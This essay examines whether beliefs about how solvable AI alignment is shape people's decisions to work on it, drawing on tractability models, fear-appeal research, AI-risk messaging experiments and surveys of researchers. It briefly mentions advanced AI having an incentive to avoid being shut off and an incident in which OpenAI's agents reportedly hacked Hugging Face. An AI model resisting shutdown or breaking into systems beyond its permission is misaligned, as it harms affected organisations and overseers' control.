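Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, argues that tractability rarely varies more than a hundredfold among problems people seriously consider. His baseline is a problem that we have a 10% chance of solving if we double the resources. If a problem were ten times less tractable, we would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to get the same 10% chance. Kwa thinks most problems that have a solution are easier than that, even starting a colony on Mars. If a problem were ten times more tractable than the baseline, we would almost certainly solve it with the next doubling, but few problems that easy are also important and neglected.

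80,000 Hours uses a wider scale for tractability, on which the most tractable problems score ten thousand times higher than the least tractable. But it considers the choice between two problems close if their overall scores differ by up to about thirtyfold. If Kwa is right, a belief about tractability will seldom be enough by itself to show that one problem is a better choice than another.

Kwa makes exceptions for problems that may have no solution, problems where returns are far from logarithmic, and problems that nobody knows how to attack. Physicists don't research teleportation, for example, because they wouldn't know where to begin. Many pessimists think alignment belongs in the last group. Rob Bensinger has said that MIRI doesn't see a promising angle of attack on the core problem. If that's right, it doesn't help to know how tractable problems usually are.

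Spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of a problem's difficulty is a way to represent ignorance, and nobody has shown that real problems follow this distribution. Cotton-Barratt calls it a crude starting point for people who have nothing better, so people who know more about a problem's structure should use that knowledge. A reader of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked why anyone should expect difficulties to follow the Pareto distribution, a related curve that Cotton-Barratt also considers.

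### What early failure says about difficulty

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks the years researchers have already spent on alignment are only weak evidence that it is very hard. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019, he argued that many algorithmic problems are either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible. We can therefore learn little from early failures about how hard a problem is, unless they lead to a proof that it's impossible.

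Cotton-Barratt's model partly supports him. When an attempt fails, we rule out the difficulties we have already passed and spread our belief over the rest of the range. With a range of 100 to 100,000 researcher-years, this gives:

| Researcher-years spent without success | Chance that the next doubling succeeds | Chance that the next single researcher-year succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.14% |
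| 1,000 | 15% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 30% | 0.004% |

Each doubling of effort is more likely to succeed than the one before, because fewer doublings remain before the top of the range, but each researcher-year is worth less because every doubling takes many more of them than the last.

The table assumes that alignment has a solution. Suppose Ruth instead starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it has none. After 10,000 researcher-years of failure, she should put that chance at 75%. Yet she should also give the next doubling of effort a 7.5% chance of success, up from 5% for the first doubling, even though she now thinks a solution is less likely to exist.

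Rohin Shah, whom AI Impacts also interviewed, doubts that Christiano's argument applies to alignment. Nobody has stated the problem formally without relying on intuitive ideas such as "trying to do something", so it may be messier than the algorithmic problems Christiano had in mind and take longer to solve. Christiano answers that if the clean versions of the problem are impossible to solve, the remaining work will probably be a long list of fairly easy tasks, which would require a more concerted effort. He adds that even a proof of impossibility would be useful, because no developer wants to build a system that nobody can align, and a proof would make it easier for developers to agree not to build one.

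How much we learn from failure also depends on what people have tried. A high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem, using every method she knows, can reasonably give herself less than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100. If she spent all those hours on one method, she has learned much less about the problem. Wu (2026) models this mathematically in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*. A person thinks up approaches without knowing how good they are and divides a fixed amount of effort among them. Only effort on a good approach can succeed, and how quickly it does depends on the problem's unknown difficulty. Someone who fails may therefore have a hard problem or a bad approach. If the approach is to blame, she should stay in the field and switch to another one.

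### When more effort buys less

The logistic example assumed that the programme would add 0.1 to the log-odds of success, whatever the initial chance. The same work may add less on a harder problem. If a pessimist puts the chance of success at 1% and expects the work to add only 0.01 to the log-odds, she expects it to raise that chance by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Someone who starts at 50% and expects the full 0.1 would expect a gain about 250 times as large. The pessimist would then have a far stronger reason to leave than the table suggests.

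But the chance of success may instead be low because hardly anyone has tried, in which case the first serious programme might add far more than 0.1. If it added 2, it would raise a 1% chance to about 7%. Forethought warns that the amount effort adds varies enormously between problems and can vary within one, so a low chance of success doesn't imply that more work is pointless.

Greenblatt claims that the risk depends heavily on how much people try. He told Transformer that basic versions of scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI systems smarter than they are, have worked better than he expected, although people have put less work into developing them than he hoped. That is some reason to think easy gains remain. But he also expects a lot to break down once models are far beyond human ability, so the next gains may take more work.

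In 2019 Christiano thought that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could bring this down to 5%. If we treat these figures as a rise in the chance of success from 90% to 95%, the effort would have to add about 0.75 to the log-odds, more than seven times as much as the programme in the table. Christiano was fairly optimistic but still thought the field was worth joining, because he expected effort to make a large difference. Like Greenblatt, he had in mind a large collective effort rather than the contribution of one more statistician.

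Effort may also achieve nothing until there is enough of it. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he thinks researchers are not on course to solve alignment in time, when they have to succeed on the first critical try. He doesn't claim it would be impossible with a century and unlimited retries. Suppose he is right about the deadline, and suppose the work takes 20,000 researcher-years but the field will manage only 5,000 before time runs out. Another 100 would make no difference.

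But more work still helps on average in Cotton-Barratt's model, which also has a threshold, because nobody knows where the threshold is. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years, going from 5,000 to 5,100 adds about 0.3 percentage points to the chance of success. A pessimist has to be confident that the threshold is out of reach to conclude that more work is pointless.

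Sometimes people can be confident about how much funding a problem needs before there is an appreciable chance of solving it. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but it was obvious that increasing the budget from $1 million to $2 million wouldn't give anyone an appreciable chance of making a vaccine and distributing it to billions of people. We know roughly what it costs to manufacture and ship vaccines, but much less about what it takes to align a system more capable than any that exists, so both optimists and pessimists should be less confident about where the threshold lies for alignment.

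### Policy work competes for the same people

Ruth also has to compare alignment research with the other things she could do, and for people worried about AI the main alternative is usually policy. *How hard a problem is alignment?* argues that clear evidence of difficulty would change how effort should be split between the two. If alignment is about as hard as the Apollo programme, which cost roughly $200 billion in today's money, governments and companies should spend far more on research. If it is impossible, the only rational course is to enforce a pause in AI development.

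People can also prefer policy without thinking that alignment is hopeless. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a summit on existential risk answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which let them name up to three sub-fields that most deserved significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of fourteen, while advocacy and policy came near the top. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and half of them gave between 14% and 50%, a middling range where effort has the most value in the logistic model. So most respondents can't have passed over technical work out of certainty that humanity was doomed or safe. They may have thought that technical research already had a larger share of the field's people, or that one more person would achieve more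 in policy.

We shouldn't take these answers as the view of everyone who works on AI risk. One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with a cluster of ideas that, in the commenter's view, represents perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. Respondents' priorities also seem to have depended on when they expected AGI. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards putting in fewer.

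Attendees broadly agreed that the field is shorter of talent than of money. If so, policy and technical work do compete, because Ruth can't do both full time, even if a funder can pay for both. Policy work probably has diminishing returns too. Cotton-Barratt extends his analysis from single problems to whole areas of work, including lobbying for a range of related policies, so each person may add less as more people move into policy.

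Someone who leaves alignment because its prospects are poor should also check that the prospects of policy are better. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a proposal for countries to slow AI development while verifying what the others are doing. Its authors give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it happens.

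Technical work and policy can also depend on each other, as when a good outcome requires both a slowdown and a technical solution. The more likely researchers are to find a solution during the slowdown, the more worthwhile it is to campaign for the slowdown. In such cases, Forethought advises acting as if you were optimistic about the part you aren't working on, because your work will matter only if that part succeeds. If Ruth gives up on alignment because she thinks it is impossible, she should campaign for a lasting ban rather than a ten-year slowdown meant only to give alignment researchers more time. If she thinks alignment is possible but slow, the ten-year slowdown could give researchers the time they need.

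An organisation has more freedom than Ruth does, because it can prepare for several levels of difficulty at once. *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* describes research meant to cover scenarios from those where safety turns out to be easy to those where it is extremely difficult. 80,000 Hours similarly advises large, coordinated groups to spread out over several areas, and each member to consider what they are good at compared with the rest of the group.

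On 80,000 Hours' scale, someone exceptionally well suited to a problem has 100 times the impact of someone who is a bad fit. Kwa's entire range for tractability is also a factor of 100. Motivation is part of fit, and someone who finds a field totally demotivating will have almost no impact in it. If Ruth believes that alignment has a 10% chance of success instead of 50%, the value of her work may fall by less than a factor of three in the logistic model, but it could fall much more if that belief makes her too miserable to work well.

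## What experiments show about fear, hope and willingness to act

We can't use the formulas for tractability to predict whether a bleak estimate would leave Ruth too miserable to work. The formulas also assume that higher stakes are a reason to do more, provided the work would help, but frightened people may not behave that way. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments to find out when fear makes people act and when it makes them avoid thinking about the threat. The experiments test fear appeals, which are messages that describe a threat to persuade people to take a recommended action. Most of the experiments are about health, but a few recent ones are about AI.

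### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, set out an influential theory of fear appeals, the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) explains how the model applies to public warnings.

According to the model, a person who hears a warning first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, she does nothing. If it seems serious, she judges whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether she is able to do it (self-efficacy). If she thinks she can avert the threat, she tries to control the danger. Otherwise, she tries to control her fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that someone is manipulating her. A sunbather who reads about skin cancer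 might buy sunscreen, or might conclude that it's too late for her and stop thinking about it.

The size of a threat determines how strongly people respond, and their confidence in the remedy determines whether they act or become defensive. More fear always makes people who are very confident in the remedy readier to act, and it makes those with no confidence defensive at once. People with moderate confidence try harder as the threat grows, until it begins to outweigh their confidence and they give up, which Witte calls the critical point. When a message doesn't mention a remedy, people rely on what they already believed about one.

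People also need to feel threatened before they will use even a cheap and effective remedy. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses and cause lung cancer. In 1988 American health officials advised about 80 million households to test for it. The tests were simple and inexpensive, but hardly anyone responded. People assumed their own homes had less radon than average, and they greatly underestimated how dangerous it was.

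Witte's two kinds of efficacy correspond only loosely to the five beliefs about whether alignment can be solved. If the recommended action is to join alignment research, response efficacy is mainly the belief that added effort would help, which normally presupposes that a solution exists. Self-efficacy, such as Ruth's belief that she could learn interpretability, is one part of her belief that she personally could help. She might be sure she could learn it and still doubt that one more researcher would make any difference, which is a doubt about response efficacy.

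If Ruth believes that others will solve the problem in time without her, she sees less of a threat, like a householder who never tests for radon. But if she thinks nobody will solve it because too few years are left, she may become more afraid and also lose confidence in the remedy.

The model therefore predicts that pessimism about the danger will draw people into alignment work if they think the work would help, and that frightened people who are pessimistic about the work will avoid the subject. But the model has only one recommended action. Witte counts angry protests by people who live near a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear. Someone who decides that alignment is hopeless and campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI is still responding to the danger, but with a different remedy, and an experiment that asked only about alignment research would record her response as a failure.

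### Whether fear without a remedy backfires

Communicators often learn a strong version of Witte's theory. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide to the theory, warns that frightening health messages can backfire if they don't explain how to reduce the risk. If that held for AI, describing the danger without offering a solution would drive people away from the problem.

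*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people, to test whether frightening messages persuade people. Each experiment compared people who saw a more frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average, the more frightening message moved people 0.29 standard deviations in the direction it recommended, so the typical person who saw it ended up further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group.

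Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had an effect of 0.43 when the message also assured people that the recommended action would work or that they could do it, and a smaller but still positive effect of 0.21 when it did neither. They looked for conditions under which fear appeals backfire on average and found none.

Some individual experiments did find a negative effect. In one about bulimia, fear moved people 1.40 standard deviations towards the recommended action when the message made that action sound easy and effective, and 0.60 away from it when the message didn't. But each comparison involved only 22 people. A much larger experiment, with over 270 people in each comparison, found an effect of 0.81 in the first case and almost exactly zero in the second.

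Two years earlier, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had reached a less favourable conclusion about fear. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, and found six. In these, raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (an effect of 0.31), and raising efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (0.71). One of the three explained on the website Sciencer (2016) that earlier reviews had included too many experiments that couldn't settle the question. An experiment that doesn't make anyone more confident of removing the threat can't show whether fear works on people who are confident. Peters and colleagues advise against threatening messages unless a pilot study shows that the messages also raise efficacy.

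The two meta-analyses disagree about whether fear has any effect when efficacy is low. Part of the disagreement comes from what they measured, since stated intentions are easier to change than behavior. They also define low efficacy differently. Many of the messages without a remedy in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection probably reached people who already knew one. Smokers, for example, usually know that quitting would lower their risk of cancer. Six experiments are also too few to distinguish no effect from a small one.

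Both are compatible with the conclusion that frightening people without offering a remedy usually works less well than offering one, and may not change behaviour at all. Neither supports the claim that it generally makes people behave worse. However, in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), Witte and Mike Allen found that fear appeals produce both useful action and defensive avoidance. The average effect can be positive even if some people respond by avoiding the message.

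Making a message more frightening may not help much either. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared high with moderate levels of fear in 21 samples and found a difference of -0.05, close to zero. They concluded that beyond a certain point, more fear adds nothing. Witte's model instead predicts a critical point beyond which people of moderate confidence turn away. The experiments Tannenbaum and colleagues analyzed compared different people, but later studies that followed the same people found that persuasion rises with fear and then falls, which fits Witte's prediction better.

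### Belief in the remedy and belief in oneself

In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) meta-analysed 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people and found an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour. Fear appeals worked better when they told people that the recommended action was effective. Telling people they were capable of the action made no measurable difference, whether or not the message also said that the action worked.

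| Meta-analysis | Outcomes | Effect of fear with efficacy | Effect of fear without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.43 (either kind) | 0.21 |
| Peters and colleagues | Behaviour only | 0.31 (high efficacy) | None detected |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | Intentions and behaviour | 0.35 (response efficacy) | 0.18 |

If this result carried over to alignment, recruiters would do better to persuade Ruth that more research would help than to tell her how talented she is. But there is little evidence about self-efficacy. Of the 84 manuscripts that Bigsby and Albarracín examined, only one varied the two kinds of information separately. It studied women and exercise, with 40 people in each comparison, and fear had its largest effect when the message contained no reassurance of either kind, according to Tannenbaum and colleagues' figures. Most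 of the behaviours in this literature are also easy. Nearly everyone knows how to put on sunscreen, whereas many people who could imagine working on alignment have good reason to wonder whether they can.

Bigsby and Albarracín also separated messages that left out the remedy from messages that cast doubt on it. The second kind is more relevant to alignment, because a well-known researcher who calls the problem hopeless is casting doubt on any remedy. In 17 comparisons, frightening messages that questioned whether the recommended action worked still moved people in the recommended direction, with an effect of 0.23. When messages questioned people's ability to take the recommended action, the effect was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. Messages that raised both doubts were associated with worse results than messages that raised neither, but that difference could also have been chance.

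The doubts raised in these experiments were mild, so the results don't show that people stay interested in a problem after hearing that it is insoluble. Readers of one message learned that they could become infected with HIV even while using a condom, which is true but leaves condoms well worth using. Few researchers have tried anything stronger, probably because persuading people that they can't protect their health is unethical. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about the kind of despair some alignment researchers express.

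### Fear and hope about AI

Johanna Roniger came closest to testing hope about AI risk in an experiment for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to join a control group. All three said that AI was advancing fast and that future systems might cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping control. One covered only the risks, another highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the third began with fear and ended with hope.

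The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. It also led to the strongest support for a six-month pause in some AI development. People were more likely to support the pause if they felt more afraid and less likely if they felt more hopeful.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it most, but the differences between the articles were too small to rule out chance. Roniger's analysis suggests that hope may have done at least as well as fear because readers of the hopeful article thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible. Witte would expect this if regulation is the recommended action, since people support it more when they think it will work.

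Hope seems to have affected support for regulation differently from support for a pause. An article about promising safety work gives readers a reason to think regulation could succeed, but it also makes a pause seem less necessary. News of progress in alignment research could likewise attract people to the field or reassure them that they aren't needed.

Readers of either article, fearful or hopeful, were more likely than the control group to say they would read more about AI risk or start a conversation about it in the next six months. Strong fear and strong hope both predicted these intentions. This is the only result in the experiment that resembles a first step into the field. The effects were small, and Roniger didn't check what people did afterwards.

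Roniger acknowledges that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and she finds it hard to draw solid recommendations from this experiment alone. A commenter pointed out that she used only one article for each emotion, so some other feature of the articles could explain the differences. Roniger randomly assigned which article people read, but not how they felt, so we can't be sure that fear or hope caused what they said afterwards. People who already favoured a pause may have been more likely to feel afraid.

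In two experiments described in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI*, messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI research indirectly, partly by making people more hopeful. The effects varied with people's confidence in what scientists can achieve together. That kind of confidence is more relevant to alignment than confidence in protecting oneself with sunscreen, but the experiments concerned research into beneficial uses of AI, which people are unlikely to support out of fear.

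Other experiments varied the danger described but not the remedy. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which warnings would move people to sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans messages from a set of 18 on six themes, four at a time, and asked which were the most and least compelling. People found messages about jobs and children most compelling and those about existential risk least compelling. Among people aged 18 to 24, who are often choosing a career, existential risk ranked fourth of the six themes.

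The method measures only relative appeal, so a message can lose every comparison and still persuade people. Participants also didn't have to take any action, such as signing a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy organisations and an agency, use the result to argue that campaigners should talk about everyday harms.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people dismiss warnings of extinction because thoughts of death make them defensive. But Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions from the same theory of how people respond to death and found support for none of them. Trippenbach and colleagues' results also fit the theory poorly, since messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk. Perhaps people found extinction by AI hard to believe. Researchers at the University of Zurich likewise found that people take specific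 present harms from AI more seriously than abstract future scenarios.

Vivid details can make distant risks seem more real. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, and stories about an identifiable victim increased it more than stories about statistics.

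An account of a real incident may persuade people more than warnings from the heads of AI companies. Engagious, a research company, ran focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal Americans rated messages about AI as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in July, these executives' warnings about catastrophe persuaded liberals fairly well but left conservatives unconvinced. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, which most participants hadn't heard about. Many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them.

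Engagious gives no sample sizes. It also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the incident. Most surprisingly, people in the first round supported six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. In Witte's model, people who see no threat should have little interest in a remedy, but these participants had also heard about present problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, and may have wanted the measures for those reasons. Some liberals in August doubted that government could enforce the rules or that companies would obey them, and a more frightening story wouldn't have eased these doubts about whether the remedy would work.

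### Newcomers and experts

The Harvard event whose audience was so worried about AI also shows how much people's views can change in an hour. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of MIRI, gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then presented counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. The respondents' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe rose from about 50% to about 70%.

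| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 |

The less people knew beforehand, the more their estimates tended to rise. Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between familiarity and people's estimates before the event, so experts' estimates can't have failed to rise merely because they started near the top of the scale. Experts' estimates appeared to fall, but that result rests on two people and could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, one of which was that models trained on human writing may be easier to align. If so, a reason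 for optimism about alignment made those two less worried, but the survey had no question about this.

The event had no control group, and people who have just heard the president of MIRI speak may feel they should give a higher number, even anonymously. But the contrast with experts is consistent with Severin Field's small experiment, in which reading about AI risk barely changed the views of researchers, most of whom had chosen AI as their profession.

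People who have already heard a warning many times may learn little from hearing it again. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* reports an experiment in which about 370 people read an article that made the virus sound either more or less threatening. Afterwards, the two groups were almost equally willing to follow health advice. But the more frightening article had raised its readers' sense of threat by only 2%, so the experiment is very weak evidence about what more fear would do.

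Messages about whether alignment is solvable might therefore matter most to people who are still forming a view. An established researcher has seen which methods work and has colleagues to argue with. Ruth, who knows the field mainly from a few essays and a funder's offer, depends much more on what other people say. But the Harvard survey asked only about risk and whether reducing it should be a global priority, so we don't know whether the newcomers left thinking that anyone could solve alignment, or whether any of them did anything about it.

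### From concern to effort

Research on climate change gives some reason to doubt that concern leads to effort. Like AI risk, climate change is a problem no individual can solve alone, and people often say they feel helpless about it. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024) compared several ways of encouraging action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Stirring up negative emotions increased people's willingness to share information about the climate by 12.1%, more than any other method. But no method increased the most effortful behaviour, a tree-planting task, and several reduced it.

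In a climate study, gloomy messages were among those that made people less willing to work at getting trees planted, though they made people keener to share a post, which takes a few seconds. Among people sceptical about climate change, they also lowered support for climate policies. The study didn't establish that helplessness was why people were less willing to work at tree planting. Reading something upsetting could leave people distracted or tired, or they might feel they had done their part by sharing a post. But retraining for a new career is much more like planting trees than like sharing a post, so the result is a reason not to infer willingness to retrain from willingness to share.

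*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested a more personal appeal, using AI to write letters to American parents as if from the future. The letters increased parents' emotional engagement but had clear limits as a way to get them to engage with climate action. The researchers note that reading a single message may not be enough to change deeper beliefs.

Most fear appeals recommend something that protects the person who does it. A smoker who quits gets most of the benefit, but someone who joins alignment research hardly changes their own chance of surviving. Fear may therefore be a weaker motive for such collective work. In Bigsby and Albarracín's data, fear appeals about the environment had an effect of 0.06, compared with 0.55 for those about cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger effect, 0.24, for messages about the environment or society, so fear may still have some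 influence there.

A career also demands years of effort. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had an effect size of 0.43 when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting a vaccination, and 0.21 when they recommended repeated action. This suggests that a frightening talk would be more likely to get Ruth to apply for a job than to keep her in a difficult one until 2030. By then she would also have had time to change her mind about how solvable alignment is, perhaps because of the work itself.

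### Why averages may mislead about careers

Most experiments on AI risk test what persuades the public, so the average response matters. But a field of about 600 people can grow quickly by persuading a tiny fraction of those who hear about it. Suppose two speakers each address 10,000 computer science students. The first makes almost everyone slightly more sympathetic and inspires five of them to start working on alignment. The second strikes most of the audience as a crank but inspires twenty. The first speaker would score higher in a survey of attitudes, even though the second recruited four times as many people.

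Warnings about extinction did worst with the public, but they might still work well for recruiting future alignment researchers. Trippenbach and colleagues remark that people already in AI safety were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", and think they may be unusual in this. But this observation, like surveys of the field, leaves out anyone who despaired at the same warnings.

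We also don't know whether people who respond to fear make good researchers. Someone can apply for a job because she is frightened and then find that fear makes it hard to think. Funders may be different again, since they don't need to believe that they could do the research themselves. A donor's self-efficacy is little more than having money and knowing whom to give it to, so beliefs about response efficacy might matter even more for donations than for careers.

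None of these experiments recorded whether anyone changed career, applied for a research post or donated to AI safety. A training organisation such as BlueDot Impact could test this by randomly sending prospective applicants one of two articles. Both would describe the same danger, but one would argue that more alignment research would reduce it and the other that more research probably wouldn't help. The organisation would then count applications, and check a year later who was still working on alignment. If 2% of people normally apply, it would need about 3,800 readers for each article to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 3%, and it would have to be willing to send half of them an argument against applying.

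## Why people enter alignment research or stay out of it

Without a randomised trial, we mostly have to rely on what people say about their own career choices. Psychologists often explain such choices with expectancy-value theory, which Jacquelynne Eccles and her colleagues developed in the 1980s to explain why some pupils go on with maths and others drop it. According to the theory, people choose an activity if they expect to do well at it and value it. They may value it because they enjoy it, it fits their idea of who they are, or it helps with their other goals, and they weigh this against its drawbacks. In simple versions, motivation is expectancy times value, so someone who is sure she will fail won't try, however much she cares.

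"Expectancy" here means how well a person expects to do herself, which is close to Witte's self-efficacy. If Ruth thought that the field as a whole would fail, that belief would lower the value of the work to her rather than her expectancy, because she wants to help prevent a catastrophe. It would matter much less to a colleague who just likes the mathematics. If the theory is right, pessimism about alignment should put off people who want to prevent a disaster more than people who come for the puzzles or the salary.

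### Accepting that there is a problem

Researchers have to think alignment needs solving before they can worry about whether it is solvable. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Vael Gates (2022) used interviews with 97 AI researchers from February and March 2022 to study what makes researchers receptive to that idea. Gates presented each researcher with the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Gates and the researcher then discussed the researcher's objections for the rest of the 40- to 60-minute call.

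Almost all the interviewees had submitted papers to one of two large machine-learning conferences, and the largest group was 38 PhD students. In a comment on the interviews, Gates recalled that fewer than 5% of the invited conference authors had replied. The invitation offered money and didn't mention AI safety, so people who were already worried shouldn't have been more likely to reply. But friendly, sociable people with time to spare were more likely to, and they may also have been more polite about the interviewer's arguments.

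Fifty-five people accepted the first argument at some point in the conversation, and forty never did. Gates's talk *Risks from advanced AI* (2022) reports that some of those who rejected it expected normal progress to solve alignment automatically. Others thought developers would test systems and fix any faults before releasing them. Many assumed that companies or governments already had the problem under control. Their optimism about alignment gave them a reason to carry on with what they were doing.

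Beliefs about when AGI would arrive also mattered. Nobody who thought it would never arrive expressed interest in alignment research, and interest declined the further off people expected it to be. Seven people said they would need to know what kind of AGI was coming before they could make it safe, which is close to saying that alignment is intractable for now. In the talk, Gates sympathised with a similar objection, that it is hard to predict how future systems will fail, and agreed that anyone who expects AGI in 300 years should probably wait. Few people can justify waiting on those grounds in 2026, when researchers have highly capable systems to experiment on.

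### Why researchers said no

Fifty-five people answered a question about whether they would work on alignment. Three already did, and 13 were interested but had reservations. Among the 50 who also said whether they accepted the argument for alignment, 32% of those who accepted it were interested in the work or already doing it, compared with 31% of those who didn't. However, people who rejected the argument were often not asked about working on alignment, because the question might have annoyed them. Only about 13 of them answered it, and they were probably more open-minded than the others who rejected the argument.

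Those who weren't interested mostly gave one of three reasons.

- It wasn't their problem, because they had other interests, priorities or responsibilities.
- They were not at the forefront of such research and wouldn't be a good fit.
- They would need to see an example of the danger in current systems.

The belief that alignment can't be solved was not among the main reasons for staying out of alignment research. It is easy to confuse with those reasons because they all lead to the same decision, but what would change a person's mind depends on the reason. Someone who studies computer vision because she loves it won't switch fields on hearing that alignment is more tractable than she thought. Someone who doubts her own ability needs training, or an honest opinion from somebody who knows her work. Someone who wants an example of the problem isn't yet convinced that it exists. She could have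 found one in 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, though we don't know whether any of the 97 people changed their plans because of it.

The interviews don't prove that hopelessness had no influence. Someone who says "I have other priorities" may have chosen those priorities partly because alignment seemed unlikely to be solved. One person also did most of the sorting of answers into categories, and nobody systematically checked it. The bigger problem is that only about four in ten interviewees had heard of AI alignment, and people are unlikely to despair of a problem they have just learned about. Interviewing people who have read about alignment for years would be a better way to find those who stay away because they think it is hopeless.

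Nearly all of the 13 who were interested wanted to learn more, or wanted a more specific research question or some incentive to work on one. Gates concludes that researchers asked about working on alignment consider whether they are free to take on a project close to their existing research. People trying to recruit them should therefore offer concrete technical problems instead of general philosophical ideas.

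This advice is sensible, but it leaves open which belief a concrete problem changes. If someone shows Ruth a well-defined question about estimating rare failures, she may realise that her experience with floods is useful and become more confident in herself. She may also realise that some alignment questions have answers, and so see the whole field as more tractable.

### What people did afterwards

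Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the participants, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had caused them to take new action at work.

These numbers are high for a single conversation, but hard to interpret. The question about beliefs didn't cover which beliefs had changed or in which direction, so someone who had become less worried could also say yes. In fact, people who had rejected the alignment argument were more likely to report a lasting effect than those who had accepted it. "New action" could mean anything from reading a paper to starting a research project. There was also no comparison group, and several striking new AI models appeared in April and May 2022, between the interviews and the email.

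None of the 12 people who took new action had said during the interview that they were interested in working on alignment. Among those who replied to the email, 7 of the 28 who had said no to alignment research later took new action, compared with none of the 11 who had been interested. The numbers are small enough for this to be chance, but they are a reason to be cautious about treating stated interest as a first step into the field, including when interpreting the experiments on fear and hope.

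A later project had similar results on a larger scale. Arkose, a nonprofit that tried to bring experienced machine-learning professionals into technical AI safety, held calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025, and reported that 78% said the call had sped up their involvement. But Arkose had said in an earlier funding appeal that only 52% of professionals filled in the feedback form. If that rate held throughout, about 40% of the people called reported this benefit. The calls also didn't cause all of this involvement, since some of these people would have got involved anyway.

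### Trying to get in

Suppose Ruth is convinced, wants to help and thinks she could. From here on, practical conditions become far more prominent in what people report.

*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* covers a survey run in early 2021 by AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field. When asked what would help them, people in industry tended to want jobs, internships, fellowships and ways to signal their ability to employers, while academics were more likely to want reading lists, overviews and project ideas. *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses* reports that some respondents wished for someone more experienced to work with. The field-building analysis also covers 61 people surveyed for AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. Most planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next, and only two planned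 to seek funding.

People may seem to need jobs more than money because they did not know they could apply for grants. A person who helped run the AI Safety Support survey recalled that a substantial fraction of respondents asked for help that already existed.

These surveys were designed to find practical obstacles, so they also provide little evidence about how beliefs about solvability affect people's careers. In Australia and New Zealand, people who worked in AI safety or hoped to do so rated fifteen barriers to their careers. A lack of well-paid local jobs ranked highest, with a lack of mentors a close second, but none of the fifteen was about whether anyone could solve alignment.

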